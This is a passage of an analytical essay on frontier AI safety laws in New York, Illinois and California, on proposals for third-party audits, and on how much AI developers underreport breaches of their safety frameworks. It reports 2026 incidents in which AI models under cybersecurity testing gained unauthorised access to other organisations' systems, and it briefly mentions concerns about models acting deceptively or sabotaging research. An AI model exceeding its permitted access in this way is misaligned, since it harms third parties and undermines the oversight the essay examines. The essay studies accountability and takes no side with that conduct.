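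The main difference from California is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to put the act into effect, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Because it specialises in AI developers, it may notice a doubtful report sooner than an attorney general with many other duties, but it would not discover the missing filter by reading reports.

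### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a company that later grows past that threshold has 90 days before the requirement applies.

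According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, auditors must evaluate whether the company complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The company must publish a summary of the audit and give regulators a redacted version. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, and access to the company.

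This is the closest counterpart to an auditor attestation in any of the three laws. The auditor examines the company's conduct directly instead of vouching for the company's statement about it. An auditor who tested the controls over the filter would ask who can switch it off and whether the safety team must approve. Even if the drug company's exemption had ended before the audit, the auditor might report that a salesperson could grant another.

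The developer still sets most of the audit criteria. If a "material gap" can include a commitment missing from the framework, auditors may be able to criticise a weak framework. If the term covers only failures to carry out the framework, a developer could improve its audit results by promising less.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a significant change from self-reported compliance and compares it with the audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

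### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must explain their qualifications and methods, and the agency must develop procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

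These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the developers they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to publish what it found at a particular developer. The agency can't require these organisations to audit compliance with state law, so one could earn the state's designation even if it only tests models.

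A developer might still have reasons to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Customers may also ask for an audit. But developers that expect a bad result can decline to be audited, as exempt public companies can decline auditor attestation.

AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits that AB 1405 covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and may not take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would impair their independence. The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, whereas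 PCAOB inspectors review auditors' work even when no one has alleged a violation.

### Europe and the companies' own commitments

The EU AI Act relies more on a regulator, and a code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act. Homewood and colleagues report that the code's third draft, in 2025, recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their frameworks. The developer would therefore make the first judgement. It could give this job to its internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests using them for the risk assessments under the code.

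Some companies had promised outside checks before any law required them. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance with their frameworks. OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls. A security audit covers only some of a framework's promises. For example, it might show that a model is hard to steal without showing whether staff tested the model before its release.

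SB 53 gives such commitments some legal force. If a developer's framework promises a yearly outside review of its compliance and the developer skips it, the developer has broken its framework and California can fine it. But the developer can remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. A cautious company lawyer might advise against making the promise at all.

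Outsiders who investigate a developer may also need its help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services to investigate a security incident involving OpenAI's agents in 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that OpenAI provided the services free and that METR's tools included a model from the same family as those it was investigating. A developer that supplies the tools for an investigation can influence how much investigating the outsider can afford to do, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

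### Proposals for outside compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for checking compliance. They set out three versions of a voluntary review, which the table simplifies.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and specialists |
| Evidence | Documents such as organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and computer systems |
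| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| Effect on releases | None | The company delays some until it complies in a few key areas | The company delays some until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Yearly | Yearly |

The minimalist review would do little for outsiders. The reviewer would see that the developer has a safety team and a policy on filters, but the public would learn only that a review took place. Unlike an attestation, it would not give the public an opinion.

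In the more demanding versions, the reviewer breaks the framework into specific controls. The promise to run the filter for every customer might become three controls: only two named employees can switch it off, the safety team approves each exception, and someone compares the approvals with the actual settings every week. The sales manager's decision would violate at least one of them.

Some commitments are too vague to audit. Anthropic's 2025 framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a commitment it could hardly violate. Homewood and colleagues recommend specifying the conditions that would trigger a consultation. That would make audits more useful, but under SB 53 it would also make the framework easier to violate. Developers therefore have a legal reason to stay vague, unless regulators or customers object.

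Employees may also keep quiet during a review because they fear retaliation, think nothing will change, or own shares and don't want to delay a valuable release. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews and anonymous surveys. These could help if the drug company's exemption bothered someone in sales, but not if everyone there thought it was routine.

### Internal audit at AI developers

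*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that developers should have internal auditors who examine risk management and report to the board. Schuett observes that dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and go undetected, and that developers don't seem to follow best practice in governing risk. Internal auditors could check whether the safety team's procedures work, and give the board information that doesn't come from the executives who want to release the model.

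Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individuals who can recognise an ineffective practice. Someone trained to audit payments might not realise that one unfiltered account matters. In a secretive industry, a company can show internal auditors almost everything, including material it would withhold from outsiders, but the public would still have to rely on the developer's word.

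### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety claims using extensive access to confidential information. Auditors would compare a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices, so they would assess adequacy as well as compliance. They would also examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

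The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend that all frontier developers start there. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. An auditor at level 2 would be much more likely to see the list of accounts.

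At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which is more than the reasonable assurance financial auditors give. Brundage and colleagues accept that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible and propose research to make them feasible.

They also warn that an audit of an AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks. If the auditor checks the filter in March and the sales manager removes it in June, anyone relying on the March report will wrongly believe the filter is still in place. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Automated monitoring could help, for instance by alerting the auditor whenever someone switches off the filter.

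Several contributors to the paper work at organisations that could sell such audits or help set standards for them, so they have an interest in the outcome, as accounting firms do in attestation.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

Compliance reviews require employees' time as well as reviewers' fees, and some of the cost is the same regardless of scope. Homewood and colleagues accept that the cost may be too high for smaller AI companies. This is also the usual argument for exempting small public companies, but it is weaker for the developers that Illinois covers. If an AI audit cost $2.2 million, ten times the median fee increase that GAO found when public companies lost their exemption, that would be 0.44% of revenue for a developer with sales of $500 million. Nobody yet knows what a thorough audit would cost, but METR's $400,000 bill for computing alone suggests that it could be expensive.

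A more serious objection is that outside review could expose a developer's secrets. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a fault during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. They suggest that developers log every file a reviewer opens, split sensitive work among several people and keep the most secret documents in a guarded room.

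Most of the evidence in the filter example is much less sensitive than the weights. An auditor needs the dates of the tests, the list of accounts and the record of who changed the settings, none of which would let anyone copy the model. Secrecy is a better reason for limiting what auditors can take away or publish than for refusing an audit. But secrecy makes a public summary harder to judge, because readers can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing detail.

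The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. Large accounting firms know how to test compliance and protect secrets, but Homewood and colleagues rate their AI expertise as low. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but in 2025 had no experience with compliance reviews. The two kinds of firm could work together, though each might then assume the other had checked the filter.

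A small market also threatens auditors' independence. If an evaluation firm earns a third of its income from one developer, an unfavourable report could cost it that income. The firm may also sell model tests to the developer and then have to judge whether the developer responded properly to the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such relationships and wait before taking jobs in the industry. They also call for a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

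The states may have little of this in place when the first audits begin. Illinois's audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, the same day as California's deadline for deciding how to designate verification organisations. California's registry of auditors may not open until a year later.

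## How much underreporting to expect from AI developers

The evidence from financial reporting suggests that AI developers who certify their own compliance will report fewer failures than they have. The argument has three premises:

1. Reports on controls that no outsider has verified miss failures that outside testing would find.
2. They miss them because companies search poorly, grade what they find too leniently, and lose by disclosing it.
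3. AI developers have the same problems.

If all three are true, self-certified compliance will understate developers' failures to follow their safety frameworks.

At the companies Bedard and Graham studied, outside testing exposed many deficiencies that management had missed. The case for outside testing is weaker for small exempt companies, since several studies found no sign that their accounts were worse without an attestation. An outsider will probably find something management missed, but it may not be much.

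The causes of underreporting matter because Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until 2028. Until then, estimates of how much AI developers leave out have to be based largely on why other companies leave things out. If small companies underreport mainly because they have too few accountants, a developer with billions of dollars in revenue may not share the problem, but it probably does if the main reason is that disclosure is expensive.

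### One developer and 50 commitments

Suppose a developer broke 8 of the 50 commitments in its framework last year. Its staff discover 6 of the 8. They decide that 4 were real breaches and the other 2 were close enough to what the framework intended. The company discloses 2 of the 4 and quietly fixes the other 2. The public reads that the developer kept 48 of its 50 commitments, when it kept 42.

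The developer has disclosed 6/8 × 4/6 × 2/4 = 25% of its breaches. The table shows what happens under other guesses.

| Guess | Found | Counted as breaches | Disclosed | Share of the 8 disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 6 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Staff find half as many | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13% |
| Staff count everything they find | 6 | 6 | 3 | 38% |
| The company discloses every breach it counts | 6 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
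| All three guesses are favourable | 7 | 6 | 6 | 75% |
| All three are unfavourable | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Some underreporting is hard to avoid, because a complete report requires the developer to find, count and disclose every breach. But nobody has the data to rule out any row, so the amount could be almost anything. The number of breaches is also a guess, because a developer that broke only 2 commitments and disclosed both would publish the same statement as this one.

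Figures from finance can't replace the guesses because they don't measure how often an AI developer notices or admits a broken promise. Ge and colleagues estimated how many small companies had an unreported weakness, and Rice and Weber counted warnings at companies whose accounting errors had already come to light.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

The best evidence on detection comes from incidents in which AI models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The table shows how each incident was discovered.

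| Incident | Who noticed first | Who told the public | Time from incident to disclosure | Time from developer's discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face, the company whose systems the models entered | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 | 10 days until OpenAI's disclosure | 1 day |
| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic on July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
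| Anthropic, January | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | Anthropic in September | About 8 months | Weeks |
| Google, May | Irregular, the firm that ran the test | The Wall Street Journal, with Google confirming on September 18 | About 4 months | About 7 weeks |
| Meta | Not reported | Meta | Not reported | Not reported |

The Google dates come from Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which mentions Meta's earlier disclosure but gives no dates for it.

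OpenAI's figure of one day makes the company look better than it should, because some of its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, about eight weeks before the company told the public anything. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what that team had seen. As with the freezer maker's returns, one department knew something that another needed.

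OpenAI's alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion, but it was not monitoring these tests.

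Anthropic had not noticed that its supposedly sealed test machines were connected to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began looking on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents the next day. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the incidents, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, so its disclosure is good evidence against assuming that developers conceal whatever they can.

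That first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January incident. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found the January incident if it hadn't been preparing for METR's investigation. Managers of a company exempt from auditor attestation don't have a comparable outside review to prepare for.

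Google's case is the clearest example of late disclosure. Irregular alerted Google at the end of July, but Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed such a lapse. Google argued that the incidents didn't warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. It also said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

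Google may not have broken any rule by staying silent. But, as at Magnum Hunter, a lack of harm is a poor test of how serious a control failure was.

### Two reports on one incident

On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The same day, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent report. The independent report is longer, at 91 pages to OpenAI's 37 (Fortune, 2026), but it answers fewer of the questions a compliance auditor would ask.

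| | OpenAI's account | Independent report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 12 to July 20 | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the data from July 7 or later |
| How the models behaved | Covered | Covered in much more detail |
| Warnings that OpenAI missed in May | Covered | Out of scope |
| Whether safeguards worked | Covered | Out of scope |
| OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes | Covered | Out of scope |
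| Control over publication | OpenAI | The investigators, with OpenAI able to redact non-public information |

OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was not part of their job. The two reports therefore don't verify each other on the point most important for compliance, and readers have only OpenAI's word for which warnings it missed.

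OpenAI was fairly candid about the weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and conceded that they had contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with that admission. But OpenAI made it after the breach was public, when it would have been hard to claim that its controls had worked. The same is true of companies that admit a material weakness only when they restate their accounts.

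The independent report also shows how much an outsider's findings depend on access. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They eventually spent six days there and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of which came from a simple search for any model that had been involved. They say the extra visits led them to revise and expand the report significantly. They still could not question the main model or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

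### Lenient grades and disputed breaches

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in how it had trained its models to behave. After a fuller analysis, it called them more serious and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims. Its first assessment was too lenient by its own later standard, though few companies correct themselves so openly.

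An outside reviewer has also questioned one of Anthropic's gradings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This resembles a disagreement between management and an auditor over a deficiency, although an auditor giving an adverse opinion would use a much stronger word than "plausible".

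Readers can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

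METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on less information, relying solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, but such a review can't catch what the report omits.

Developers have reported some lapses that outsiders would have struggled to detect. Anthropic acknowledged completing some evaluations three days late during its framework's first year. Its August 2026 risk report describes a far larger lapse. For about eleven months, the company's filters against biological weapons requests did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon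 filters off*.

This case closely resembles the hypothetical drug company where a sales manager removed the filter. Whether it violated Anthropic's framework depends on what Anthropic had promised there about such traffic. Anthropic took most of a year to correct the problem, but it did disclose it publicly.

Outsiders have alleged other breaches. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI's own framework therefore required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had said in its safety report on the model that the safeguards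 were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

The two sides mostly disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. An auditor with full access to the company could have checked which safeguards were in place, but would still have had to decide what an unclear sentence required.

In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over a late safety report. Google had promised at a 2024 summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report and published a six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). Google called the model a "preview" at the time, which leaves some room to argue about when the report was due.

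In both cases the accusers could work from published documents. The public can tell when a safety report is missing, but detecting that a filter is off requires access to the developer's systems.

### Why incidents are not a sample of breaches

The incidents in the table are not a substitute for the missing numbers for the developer with 50 commitments. A developer can have an incident without breaking its framework if the framework doesn't cover how the developer isolates test machines. It can also skip a required test, release a harmless model and have no incident.

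The incidents are also related. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search for similar incidents, and Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27, days before Irregular alerted Google. Anews reports that Irregular was involved in similar cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One contractor's faulty test environments could therefore account for several rows of the table, so the four developers may provide less evidence than four independent cases would.

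More importantly, the table contains only what somebody found and published. The day before Google's case became public, a reader might have concluded from the table that developers disclose such incidents within days of discovering them. That same week, OpenAI released six previously undisclosed examples of models misbehaving. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, but a longer list has the same limitation.

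### How AI developers differ from exempt companies

AI developers will probably report more of their failures than small exempt companies do, because they have more money and attract more attention. The freezer maker can't spare anyone to test its controls, while Anthropic had the resources to scan 481 million transcripts. Rivals, journalists and researchers also watch the largest developers closely, and some outsiders run their own tests. Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its testing of an Anthropic model in August.

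But all this money didn't prevent the late discoveries of 2026. Developers also have more to lose from bad news than the freezer maker does, particularly when they are about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is.

Vague commitments reduce recorded breaches because they are almost impossible to break. They also make lenient grading easier, because staff can nearly always find a reading under which they complied.

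Developers can rewrite their commitments too. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and had issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 8. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the February version broke promises that people had relied on. But some revisions add scrutiny. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

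If the developer with 50 commitments deleted the 4 it found hardest to keep, its breaches might fall from 8 to 4 even if it behaved the same way. Its reports could then become more accurate without its models becoming any safer.

AI developers probably underreport serious failures more because they have no agreed equivalent of a material weakness. Each company decides for itself which failures are worth disclosing, as Google did. Developers may also report trivial failures more often, since admitting that some tests were three days late does them little harm. In a simple count of lapses, those late tests and the 133 million unfiltered exchanges would each count as one.

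Underreporting is also more likely because AI developers face nothing like a financial restatement. False accounts are hard to sustain forever, because the company eventually runs short of cash or a new auditor counts the inventory. A skipped safety test may never have a visible effect, so a developer that hides one has less reason to fear being caught.

Stored records are a partial substitute. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it had kept the transcripts, and a developer could search old records again whenever it learned of a new kind of failure. But the developer decides whether to search. Transcripts of what a model did also may not show whether the right people approved its release.

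Because experienced auditors are scarce, the first audits may reveal little that developers hadn't already reported. That would be weak evidence of honest reporting if the auditors didn't know where to look. Developers also have less reason to search thoroughly for problems before an audit if they don't expect the auditor to find much.

Large AI developers probably detect more of their failures than a small exempt company would, but it is much less clear that they disclose a larger share. The most important difference seems to me to be that AI developers have no equivalent of a financial restatement. This weakens their incentive to be truthful and removes the main way to check their reports afterwards.

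### How to measure underreporting

The most useful data would come from audits of randomly chosen commitments. The developer would first publish a statement on all 50. An outside auditor would then draw 15 at random and test each one, with access to staff, systems and records. Because the developer couldn't know which commitments the auditor would pick, it couldn't prepare only those.

If there were 8 breaches among the 50 and the developer had disclosed 2 of them, a random sample of 15 would contain about 1.8 undisclosed breaches on average, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing none. A single audit could therefore miss a developer's underreporting by chance.

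Auditing ten such developers would give a better estimate. The auditors would test 150 commitments and could expect to find about 24 breaches, 6 of them already disclosed. They would estimate the conditional disclosure rate at 25%, but the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. Only 12 companies had published a framework by May 2025, so a precise estimate would take several years of audits.

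The auditors would also miss some breaches. Two teams working separately could estimate how many. Suppose one team finds 6 breaches, the other finds 4, and 3 of these were found by both. The first team caught 3 of the other's 4, so it probably finds about three-quarters of all breaches, and its 6 suggest a total of 8. Between them the teams found 7, which leaves 1 undiscovered. If some breaches are hard for anyone to find, both teams will tend to miss the same ones and the estimate will be too low.

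To learn why a breach went unreported, the auditors would need the developer's internal log of problems, showing when staff found each one and how serious they thought it was. Developers could measure their own detection sooner by planting faults. For example, a board member could have someone switch off the filter on a test account and record how long the safety team took to notice.
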